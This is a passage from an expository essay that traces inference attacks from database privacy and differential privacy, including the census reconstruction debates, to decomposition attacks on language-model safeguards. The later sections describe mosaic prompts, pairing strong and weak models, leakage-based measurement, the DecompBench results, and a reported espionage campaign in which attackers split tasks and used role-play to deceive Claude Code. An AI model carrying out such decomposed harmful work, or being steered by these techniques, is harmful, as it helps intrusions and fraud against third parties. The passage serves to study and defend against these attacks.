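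The number of searches rises quickly as the combinations get longer. When Staddon and colleagues used the program to improve the FBI's redactions, they searched for pairs drawn from the 50 most distinctive words, but drew groups of five from only 13 words. Each set of combinations took fewer than 1,300 searches, whereas groups of five from all 50 words would have taken more than two million. The program could therefore miss an inference that required several less distinctive words.

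Most of its warnings about longer combinations were also false. When it searched for groups of four words, only 7 per cent of the pages it returned used the words in a discussion of bin Laden. The researchers had to read the pages and decide which words to remove. The program suggested removing "magnate" and the figures for the number of siblings, but it missed a statement that the subject might be one of 20 children. It also recommended removing "Boston", where some of bin Laden's relatives lived, although the document mentioned the city only in the name of the Boston Globe. A reader could easily restore that word if an editor left "Globe" in place.

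Staddon and colleagues recommended using the program to assist human reviewers, not to replace them. Much of what the public knows is on the web, but a colleague's memory of when somebody joined the company is probably not.

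## Differential privacy and the limits of statistical release, 2003 to 2026

Staddon and colleagues had to estimate what outsiders know, so they searched the web. A year earlier, researchers working on statistical databases had found a guarantee, differential privacy, that requires no such estimate and covers any combination of answers. It grew out of a proof that small errors, such as those from rounding, give almost no protection against a user who can ask enough questions.

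### How much noise is too little

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database that holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a disease. An attacker may pick any group of these people and ask how many have the disease. The system answers every question with an error of at most E.

Suppose first that the attacker has unlimited time and asks about every possible group. The attacker then looks for a list of n yeses and noes that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Any list that fits is wrong about at most 4E people. The people it wrongly marks "yes" form one of the groups the attacker asked about. The true count for this group is zero, so the system's answer was at most E. The list's count for the group is within E of that answer, so it is at most 2E. That count includes everyone in the group, so the list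 wrongly marks at most 2E people "yes". By the same reasoning, it wrongly marks at most 2E people "no". With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of them right.

Nobody could ask about every group, since the number of groups that can be formed from 1,000 people has 302 digits. For a database of n people, Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only about n(log n)² questions about randomly chosen groups, or tens of thousands for 1,000 people. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard technique, to find values that fit the answers, then rounds each one to yes or no. The attack recovers nearly the whole database if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million.

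The square root comes from chance. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 100 people. A random group will contain about half of them, and the wrong yeses and wrong noes in it will partly cancel, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. This usually leaves an imbalance, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of mistakes. If the system's errors are much smaller than this imbalance, some of its answers will show that the list is wrong.

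The proof holds for any kind of error that stays below a fixed limit of this size, as *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) points out. Rounding to the nearest five, which is never off by more than 2.5, therefore fails to protect any large database that answers enough questions. Making a few answers very inaccurate does little to stop the attack either. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) describes a version that works efficiently as long as about 76 per cent of the answers are accurate enough.

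*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theorem doesn't mean an attacker can uniquely reconstruct every database. The attacker also has to be able to ask about more or less random groups, which real systems may make difficult. Diffix, a commercial query system, added more noise for every extra condition in a question, so a long description of a random group produced a useless answer. The attack in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) avoided this problem by using short conditions that selected random enough groups. It succeeded against 73 targeted records with 3,500 questions.

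A database owner who wants to add less noise has to answer fewer questions. Dwork and Nissim observed in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to allow far fewer questions than there are people. The noise then has to grow only with the square root of the number of questions, so the error is small for a few hundred questions about a million people.

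### Refusals that do not depend on the secret

Auditing avoids noise, but exact auditing can be intractable even for simple data. The audit expert of 1982 treated salaries as unknowns that could take any value, so the total of two salaries reveals neither. Yes-or-no facts allow more deductions, because a count of two for two people reveals that both are a yes. In 2000, Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that deciding whether a set of exact counts reveals anybody's yes-or-no value is coNP-complete. Like Su's labelling problem, it has no known method that is fast in every case.

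The refusals caused a separate problem, because they could also reveal protected information. Suppose a system answers questions about the highest salary in a group but must never let a user find out exactly what one person earns. A user asks for the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol, and learns that it is £90,000, which any of the three could earn. The user then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Bob. If that is also £90,000, the system can safely say so, because the user still can't tell which of them earns it. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carol earns £90,000, so the system refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so the user can work out Carol's salary from the refusal.

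In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a new question without looking at its true answer. It uses only the earlier questions and answers, which the user also has, so the user could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. In the example, at least one possible answer would expose Carol, so the auditor refuses even when Ann or Bob earns the £90,000. A classified database likewise withholds harmless answers when it refuses to confirm or deny any flight's destination.

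The audit expert already worked this way for totals, because whether a set of salary totals exposes someone depends on which people each total covers, not on the amounts. Simulatable auditing extended the principle to other kinds of question. But it still needed a common log to stop collusion, and an auditor still had to make assumptions about what users already knew.

### Why a useful release always teaches someone something

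In 1977, Tore Dalenius counted a release as a disclosure if it let someone learn more about a person than they could have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft, proved in 2006 that no useful release can prevent this if there is no limit on what users may know from other sources.

The company with 100 employees, one of them a lawyer, pays £4,100,000 in salaries, an average of £41,000. A colleague who has heard that the lawyer earns £31,000 more than the average can work out that she earns £72,000, but only after the company publishes the average.

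Dwork's proof generalizes the example. A useful release must tell users something they could not have predicted. Someone who knows a secret could encrypt it, using that unpredictable information as the key, and give a user the encrypted message in advance. The user cannot read the message until the release supplies the key. Any useful release can therefore disclose a secret to a user who has the right outside knowledge. The encrypted message is contrived, but to rule out every such case, an owner would need to know everything that users know.

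Leaving the lawyer out of the data would hardly have protected her. The average for the other 99 employees is about £40,687, so the colleague would have put her salary at £71,687. Most of what the colleague learned came from other people's records. This suggested a more achievable aim for the data's owner, which was to compare what users can learn with and without one person's data, rather than with and without the release.

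Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, defend this choice by arguing that statistical agencies publish data so that people can draw general conclusions. Such a conclusion can still harm someone. For example, a study that links smoking to cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would do so whether or not that smoker took part.

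### The definition and the noise

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith turned the comparison into a definition in 2006. Let M be a method of producing answers that involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can make any result at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the change can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that Ann's record contains a yes or a no. After seeing the output, the user can be at most 52.5 per cent sure of either. This limit holds even if the user knows everybody else's record, and the data holder doesn't need to estimate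 what the user knows.

The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is to add a random error from the Laplace distribution, in which an error becomes less likely by a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> with each unit it grows. Because one person can change a count by at most one, one person's data changes the probability of any given output by at most that factor, as the definition requires. With ε at 0.1, the error averages 10 in size and is below about 30 in 95% of cases. That would hardly affect a count of 10,000 but would make a count of five useless.

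A salary total needs more noise than a count because one person can change it by more. If the company caps the salaries it counts at £200,000, the error in a total averages £2 million at the same ε. That easily defeats a tracker aimed at the lawyer's £72,000 salary, but it also makes the £1.6 million total for the company's 40 women useless. An employer with 100,000 staff on the same average pay could publish a total of £4.1 billion with an error of about 0.05 per cent.

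Researchers could also use the definition to compare older methods. When Stanley Warner's survey method reverses one answer in five, a recorded answer is four times as likely to be true as false, so the method's ε is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4.

### Composition and the privacy budget

Earlier noise methods had no general rule for what happens when a user combines many answers. Differential privacy has a simple one, called composition: the values of ε add up. If each of ten releases uses independent noise and has an ε of 0.1, each can shift the probabilities by a factor of at most about 1.105. Together, the ten can shift them by at most that factor to the tenth power, which is about 2.72, or e<sup>1</sup>, so their combined ε is 1.

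| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Largest factor | Most that an even guess can improve to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker will often learn much less. But they hold for any method of combining the answers, including methods nobody has invented yet, even if the user chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A user who asks the same question ten times and averages the results can cut the error by about two-thirds, and the total of 1 already accounts for that.

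The owner of the data sets a privacy budget, which is the largest total privacy loss they will accept, and subtracts from it with every release. Ten answers at 0.1 use up a budget of 1. The owner could instead give one answer at 1, with a tenth of the noise, or a hundred at 0.01, with ten times as much. When the budget runs out, the system has to stop answering new questions about those data. Dinur and Nissim showed that some such limit is unavoidable, since anyone with accurate answers to enough questions could reconstruct the database. Under a relaxed definition of differential privacy, which allows a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, a large number of releases uses less of the budget than simple addition suggests.

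### Why collusion does not help

Composition doesn't depend on who receives the answers. If one budget covers every release from a dataset, it also covers any set of answers that users can pool. A thousand colluding users, or one user with a thousand accounts, can therefore learn no more about Ann than the budget allows. They can also analyse the answers for as long as they like without using more of the budget, because the analysis uses nothing new from the database.

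Giving each user a separate budget would bring back the weakness of the separate accounts that Marks and colleagues kept. Four users with a budget of 1 each could pool answers with a total ε of 4, which allows one person's record to change the probability of those answers by a factor of about 55. A hundred users could reach a total of 100, which would make the guarantee worthless. To keep the total at 1, the owner would have to give each of the hundred a budget of 0.01 and make their answers a hundred times as noisy as a single answer at 1.

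The first people to query the data can use up the whole privacy budget. An organisation can avoid this by deciding in advance which tables to publish and giving everyone the same ones, as a census agency does. The budget covers only the releases its owner controls. If a hospital and an insurer each publish statistics about the same patients with an ε of 1, the total ε for those patients is 2, although neither organisation's records show it.

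Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the published results. The protection weakens for facts that several people share. If ε is 0.1 for each person, a family of five is protected only at an ε of 0.5 for what their records reveal jointly. An army that wants to hide its total strength gets no protection, because the method is designed to publish such totals accurately.

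### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau provided the largest test of these ideas. From the 2010 census, it published more than 150 billion statistics about some 309 million people, or nearly 500 for each person. It first swapped some households between areas, but it still released tables for individual census blocks, some with only one resident.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, John Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, used 34 of the 180 sets of published tables to work out the individual records behind them. For example, if the tables show that a block has one male and one female resident, one adult and one child, and no boys, the residents must be a man and a girl. A computer can apply this reasoning to millions of blocks. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, the researchers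 could tell from the published tables alone that they had every record exactly right, with ages grouped into 38 ranges.

These records had no names and still contained the swaps, so the team tested whether an attacker could match them to people and learn something new. The most telling result concerned 3.4 million people who had unique records and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block. In the blocks with exact reconstructions, an attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

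For the 2020 census, the bureau replaced swapping with noise based on differential privacy. It kept each state's population exact because seats in the House of Representatives depend on it. In June 2021, it set ε at 17.14 for its redistricting tables about people, under the relaxed form of the definition. This corresponds to a factor of about 28 million, so the formal guarantee alone gives an individual very little protection. The case for the 2020 system depends more on Abowd and colleagues' finding that reconstruction attacks on it fail. They also reported that suppression and heavier swapping would either leave people exposed or damage the redistricting data too much.

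### The objections from data users

Many people who work with census data thought the bureau had exaggerated the threat. An early version of the bureau's work claimed an attacker could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, replied that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the tables, and that each would assign different identities to the records.

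Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the attack with guesswork. According to *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), they assigned ages and sexes at random in line with national figures, and assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78 per cent of the time, the average share of people who belong to their block's majority. On average, 41 per cent of their invented records matched real ones, against 45 per cent for the bureau's attack. According to *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), another critic, Francis, showed that guessing from block majorities works just as well on the 2020 data. He argued that the bureau can't call this guess a breach of privacy if it is willing to publish a block's majority.

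Abowd and colleagues' later results address much of this criticism. The 97 million people are those for whom the attackers could confirm the reconstruction, so Muralidhar's objection does not apply to them. The 3.4 million are people for whom guessing the majority always gives the wrong answer, but they are only about 1 per cent of the population, and the original claim covered more than half. Francis's point about majorities still holds, but differential privacy was never meant to stop people from learning what is true of a block in general.

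Critics also objected that the noise damaged the data. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) criticizes the protected data for significant inaccuracies and logical inconsistencies. It also notes that the bureau decided not to use differential privacy for its American Community Survey for the foreseeable future. Hotz and colleagues called for a moratorium on the method, partly because researchers could no longer calculate an essentially unlimited number of statistics.

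Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the bureau but gave their own views, replied that this last complaint applies to any method that protects confidentiality, because data that can be used to answer unlimited questions accurately are equivalent to the original records. They added that the bureau had kept the details of its 2010 swapping secret, so many users did not realise that it had altered the data. For 2020, it published the program and its settings. Their point about confidentiality is a good answer to the demand for unlimited statistics, but it doesn't show that the bureau chose the right amount of noise for a small town.

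### The ban on noise in 2026

On 4 June 2026, the bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued the order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order bans adding noise to any statistical product. The bureau must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or grouping. It may withhold figures only as a last resort.

The order does more than undo the changes made for 2020. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, summarise what bureau officials told a statistics conference in August. The officials interpret the ban as covering swapping too, so the bureau cannot return to its 2010 method, though it may still use random samples and some random rounding. They said the last redistricting file without noise came from the 1980 census. That file had less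 detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and figures for blocks only in some areas.

Officials said the order was meant to keep public trust, because noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. Jarosz and colleagues report that the officials supported this with anecdotes but no substantial research. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that some experts suspected a political motive, which officials denied. The officials conceded that the bureau would have to stop publishing some data sets.

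The bureau's acting director said that the law still forbids publishing information that would let someone re-identify people, including by reconstructing the database. Dinur and Nissim's theorem shows why complying will be difficult. Rounding adds small, limited errors, so rounded tables are safe only if there are few enough of them. Without noise, the bureau has to publish fewer figures or less detailed ones, and the loss will be greatest for small places and small groups.

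The 2020 figures remain as published. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau promises to release trial data in mid-2027 so that users can comment before it settles its methods for 2030. Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted* in October that the White House budget office was also reviewing proposals to add a citizenship question and scale back data collection on race and ethnicity.

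## Harmful results assembled from permitted model answers, 2023 to 2026

A census agency can decide in advance which tables to publish, but a company that runs a language model cannot list the possible answers beforehand, because the model generates a new one for each request. The company instead trains the model to refuse some requests, and often adds a second program that blocks requests or answers that break the rules. Such a program is a stateless filter if it checks each request alone. The model can take earlier messages in the same conversation into account, but a user can start a new conversation at any time.

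### Forbidden wholes and permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave the first formal account of what a user can do with separate conversations. They describe a filter as a function. The provider chooses a set P of permitted texts. If a text belongs to P, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes a permitted text, such as a refusal. A user may still be able to obtain a forbidden text w, because

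w = S({e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>}),

where each e is a permitted text and S is the structure that joins them. For the student who uses the tutoring service to produce a graded essay, w is the finished essay, the parts are answers such as the outline and the list of sources, and S is the way they fit together.

The filter ensures only that each text passing through it belongs to P. The student requests each part in a new conversation and joins the parts on a computer at home, so the filter checks each part without the others and never receives S. A more accurate filter would not help, since this one has classified every part correctly. Glukhov and colleagues call the method a mosaic prompt. They note that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his robot fiction, where several robots each do something that seems innocent to them and together poison someone.

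The provider could also forbid the parts, but it would have to stop somewhere, because any text can be broken down into single letters and a model that may not produce letters is useless. The argument also has a limit at this extreme, since a student who requested each letter of an essay separately, in the right order, would have to know the essay already and would gain nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore add the caveat that the user must know the structure and which parts to ask for. The danger depends on what the parts add to the user's knowledge, and they think providers can assess it only case by case. The tutoring service greatly helps a student who can build an argument but has not done the reading, more than it helps one who cannot tell which paragraphs belong together. But the caveat is limited, because the model may also supply the structure, just as a tutoring service will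 explain how to organise an essay.

In a separate argument, the paper uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, to conclude that no filter can sort all the programs a model might write into harmful and harmless ones. The theorem shows that no general procedure can decide from the text of every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. It concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, that it "does not technically apply" to real computers. The theorem cannot be used to estimate how often a practical filter would make mistakes, and virus scanners catch many viruses despite it. It is also irrelevant to splitting, since a filter that judged every whole program correctly would still pass the harmless parts of a harmful one.

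Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and stop expecting a better-trained filter to solve it. Security engineers often work on problems that have no complete solution, and they limit the damage by controlling access and monitoring users. The 2023 paper sketches an access-control scheme for models connected to other software and stored data. The scheme divides users and sources of text into trusted and untrusted, and limits what input from the untrusted ones can do. This could, for example, prevent a stranger's email from causing a model to delete files. It would not stop the student, who has permission to receive every part, just as the access check in a multilevel database did not stop inference. Monitoring users would address the problem more directly, but the paper does not say how to do it.

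Glukhov and colleagues also considered a much stricter design, in which the model accepts only requests from an approved list and gives only approved answers. Because the number of answers would be limited, the provider could check every combination before anyone used the service. They acknowledge that the number of combinations could make this impractical, and that the model would in effect become a large lookup table. A tutoring service of this kind could not comment on a paragraph that a student had just written.

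### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that does not

A user who does not know the structure, or cannot put the parts together, may be able to have another model do that work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that seldom refused but usually could not do the task well. They reasoned that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so an attacker can give the difficult part to the capable model and the harmful part to the weaker one.

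They divided the tasks in two ways. In the first, a person chose the division, the strong model produced a sound piece of work, and the weak model altered it. In the second, the weak model proposed three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task. A student could do something similar with the tutoring service and a cheap chatbot that has no rules about homework. The chatbot could suggest three related topics that had not been set as homework, the tutoring service could write sample essays on them, and the chatbot could then imitate those samples to write the graded essay.

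In the largest experiment, the attacker wanted working computer code that contained a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. These are the results for one pair, Meta's Llama 2 70B as the weak model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the strong one:

| Who did the work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Weak model, in one request | 2% |
| Weak model, in two steps | 3% |
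| Strong model, in one request or two steps | 0% |
| Strong model first, then weak model | 43% |

The second row shows that dividing the task did little by itself. The gain came from using two models with different strengths, and it varied a good deal between pairs. With Mistral 7B as the weak model, success rose from 24 to 50 per cent. With Mixtral 8x7B, it rose only from 25 to 31 per cent when paired with Claude 3 Opus, and not at all with the smallest Claude 3 model. Llama 2 13B never exceeded 4 per cent with any partner, so the weak model still has to be good enough to use its partner's help.

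The second method produced smaller gains. On 130 hacking tasks, the best pair of models succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the best single one.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers had one model write the problems and another, GPT-4, grade the answers, because hiring experts to grade 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. They made little effort to trick the strong models into answering directly, though that might have worked better on some tasks. Their main point does not depend on the exact percentages, because the strong model gave only harmless help, and a model that perfectly followed its rules would have given the same help.

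This makes misuse harder for the provider to detect than in the original tutoring example, where the service received requests for all the parts of one essay. With two models, the provider's records show only that a student read three specimen essays on other subjects. The harmful step happens elsewhere, possibly on the user's own computer, so even a stateful monitor, which judges a request together with earlier ones, would have little to find.

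Before releasing a model, companies usually test it by itself for dangerous abilities. Jones and colleagues argue that they should also test it in combination with other available models, and repeat this for as long as it is in use, because any company's new release creates new combinations. A database officer had a similar problem, since an ordinary update could open an inference channel the day after an inspection. Testing cannot settle every case, because the ability to explain something clearly is enough to help a weaker model and is also much of what makes a tutor useful.

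### Measuring what the answers give away

Safeguard tests usually count how often an attacker gets a model to produce forbidden text. This count would be zero for the student with the specimen essays. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring what the user has learned.

They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output and either succeeds or fails, usually by using a jailbreak, a request written to get around the model's refusals. An inferential adversary wants to know something forbidden and does not care whether the model states it. Suppose the tutoring service will not answer a graded quiz question about which of four treaties ended a certain war. The student asks when the war ended and when each treaty was signed. The service answers these ordinary history questions, and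 the student picks the treaty with the matching date.

Let p<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the user gives to the correct answer before the conversation, and p<sub>2</sub> the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p<sub>2</sub> × log(p<sub>2</sub> / p<sub>1</sub>).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
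| 25% | 50% | 0.5 bits |
| 25% | 100% | 2 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 2.9 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.03 bits |

Confidence grows ninefold in each of the last two rows, so the logarithm is the same, but only the user who ends up 90 per cent sure, rather than 0.9 per cent, can act on the answer. Multiplying by p<sub>2</sub> accounts for this difference. The measure also excludes confidence in wrong answers, because a student who becomes certain of the wrong treaty has learned nothing that the service wanted to withhold.

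Denning and Morgenstern's INFER is the fraction by which a fact reduces uncertainty about a secret, whereas this measure is the amount by which a set of answers moved one user towards the forbidden conclusion.

Using the measure requires knowing what the user believed before and after. Glukhov and colleagues could find this out because their attacker was a language model, and they could read the probability it gave to each answer option. The attacker received a question that it was not supposed to get answered. It wrote three background questions, put them to a larger model protected by filters, and noted anything useful in the replies. It then wrote up to three more questions before choosing an answer.

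The test questions came from a public multiple-choice set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers kept only the questions that a filter would block if asked directly. In one case, the helper model initially assigned a probability of 10 per cent to the correct option and 84 per cent to a wrong one. After it received replies to three background questions, it assigned 98.5 per cent to the correct option.

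An earlier version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared this attack with a standard jailbreak on 99 questions. With Mistral 7B as the helper, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for the attack's background questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. In chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance, although a second helper model showed clear differences in both subjects. The background questions also set off the filters less often, about 0.3 times per attack with Mistral 7B, compared with once or twice for the jailbreak.

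The 2025 version extended the test to 744 questions, three helpers and four target models, and the background questions again worked better on average. One target had been given training meant to make it forget dangerous material, which had cut its score on the full question set from 66 to 38 per cent. The attack worked about as well against it, but the researchers lacked the computing power to tune that training, and the attack might have worked less well against a better-tuned model.

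The attack often failed because the helper wrote poor questions, which either made no sense without the original or repeated it. Some of the original questions also could not be split into useful parts. The year of a treaty, for example, is hard to work out from background facts. The test questions were a substitute for dangerous knowledge, and subject experts had not judged them explicitly dangerous. The experiment therefore shows that people can infer blocked answers from permitted ones, but not how much harm they could do with those answers.

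### Limiting the leakage

Glukhov and colleagues next asked what a safeguard would have to guarantee. They fix a number of questions, k, and a limit, ε. A safeguard meets their condition if the leakage about a forbidden question, averaged over the replies the attacker might receive, is at most ε. This must hold for whichever k questions the attacker asks and for any prior beliefs within a specified range.

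Nobody could check every possible set of k questions. But if a safeguard limits the leakage from any single answer to ε, they prove that

leakage from k answers ≤ kε + a term for the dependence between the answers.

The second term disappears if, once the forbidden answer is fixed, knowing one reply does not help anyone predict another. The leakage then adds up as losses do under a privacy budget. Otherwise, the second term can account for all the leakage. Suppose a quiz asks whether two rivers flow into the same sea, and the student thinks each river is equally likely to flow into either of two seas. Learning where one river ends leaves the chance of a match at 50 per cent, so that answer leaks nothing. Learning where both end settles the question and leaks 1 bit. A safeguard that checked each answer separately would detect no leakage.

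A decomposition attack exploits this situation, so limiting single answers is not enough without also limiting the dependence between them. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's questions are fixed in advance, but in the experiment the helper model chose its second set of questions after reading the first replies. The composition rule for differential privacy covers attackers who adapt in this way.

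To show that a safeguard could meet the condition for single answers, Glukhov and colleagues adapted a survey technique that Naurang Mangat published in 1994, of the same family as Stanley Warner's. Their randomised-response mechanism works as follows:

1. The provider finds L, the largest average leakage that any single unprotected answer could cause.
2. It divides the limit by this figure to get t = ε / L, or sets t to 1 if the limit is larger than L.
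3. For each request, it returns the model's real answer with probability t. Otherwise it returns an empty reply or some other harmless text.

An empty reply leaks nothing and a real answer leaks at most L on average, so the average leakage is at most t × L, which equals ε. Suppose the worst answer would take the student from a one-in-four guess to certainty, so L is 2 bits, and the provider sets ε at 0.5 bits. Then t is one quarter, and the service answers one request in four.

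Honest students also get a real answer to one request in four. If empty replies are worth nothing to them, the service keeps exactly the fraction t of its usefulness for every kind of request the mechanism covers. That fraction falls quickly as the number of questions grows. To keep total leakage at 0.5 bits over ten questions, the provider must limit each answer to 0.05 bits and answer one request in forty, even if leakage simply adds up.

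A user can also repeat a question after an empty reply. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of producing a real answer, ten attempts will produce at least one about 94 per cent of the time. The theorem still holds, because it allows ten answers at 0.5 bits each to reveal up to 5 bits in total, but the student had only 2 bits to learn. The guarantee is useful only if the provider limits the number of requests, and a person with several accounts would have several allowances.

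A limit on average leakage can still let some people learn the whole secret. In the example, a quarter of the students who ask a single revealing question get the full answer. A low average would give little protection if one person could do great harm with the secret. Differential privacy is stricter, because its limit holds for every possible result. The provider would also have to calculate L, which requires knowing the worst question anyone could ask and what attackers might already believe. Glukhov and colleagues offered the mechanism as an illustration and tested only the attack.

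They also proved that every safeguard meeting the condition has a cost, however it works. Measure the usefulness of an answer by how much it tells an honest user about that user's own question. This usefulness cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the limit ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question for someone who knew the forbidden answer
- the amount the reply does to support conclusions that are permitted

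The limit applies for every forbidden question, so the question that gives the smallest sum determines it. A student who wants to know how to format a bibliography loses little, because knowing which treaty ended the war would not help with that. But if another student wants to know which treaty ended the war, the honest question and the forbidden one are the same, and the second quantity is zero. The service can then tell that student hardly anything beyond ε, apart from whatever supports a permitted conclusion.

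The theorem makes precise an old complaint about databases, that raising the classification labels on data denied it to honest users as well as spies. It also shows that doctors, security engineers and others whose legitimate work is close to a forbidden subject would lose the most.

### Agents that carry out the parts

So far the user has had to assemble the answers. An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by running programs, editing files or sending messages. When an attacker splits a task between agents, each part can take effect directly, and an ordinary program can keep track of the parts.

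Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

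The group's software divided the operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software also tracked the operation and combined the results across sessions, so what the 2023 paper calls the structure S stayed outside the model.

Besides splitting the work, the operators also deceived Claude by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The case therefore shows that attackers use decomposition in practice, but not how much they could have done with decomposition alone. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

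Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. After detecting it, the company spent ten days determining the campaign's extent and banning accounts as it found them. A student who asks for one part of an essay each evening would leave no such trace. Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

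Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite the campaign as a reason to test agents systematically against decomposition. Their test, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, shared files, messages and software projects. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each with a goal and the steps that lead to it, and used programs to turn them into detailed tasks. A language model then split each task into three to nine requests, six on average.

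The researchers ran each task twice on each of seven agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the first run, the agent received the whole task at once. In the second, it received one part at a time, and the researchers cleared its memory after each part to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Its work stayed in the simulated workplace, so the agent could build on it in the next part.

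| Result | Six agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3–96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused any part of the split task | 5.5–16.6% | 1.8% |
| Completed the whole task | at most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Completed the split task | 42.7–68.3% | 32.0% |

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, refused relatively few tasks, whether whole or split. The other six models recognised almost all the harmful tasks when they saw them whole, but carried out about half or more of the same tasks when they were split into parts. Most failures on split tasks were mistakes, and at most a third were refusals. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

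A separate check shows that an attacker needed capable agents. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the undivided tasks to a small Llama model altered to stop refusing requests. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them.

The benchmark also provides direct evidence for the 2023 argument. The researchers showed each part separately to three filter models, which labelled about 97 per cent harmless. People who checked a sample agreed with 95 to 99 per cent of the labels. The filters would therefore have let the harmful whole through even though they judged the parts mostly correctly.

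Some features of the design make the agents look more vulnerable than they might be elsewhere. The researchers chose tasks that would split well, so the results do not show what share of harmful tasks can be split. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with records, where each step resembles ordinary office work. The program that split the tasks also kept incriminating details out of individual requests, so part of the fall in refusals may come from concealment rather than splitting. Because the agents lost their memory after every part, the experiment cannot show how many refusals would have returned if something had tracked the whole sequence.

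## How far the language-model problem matches the database problem

A filter that passes every part of a harmful task is much like an access check that releases a classified directory one entry at a time.

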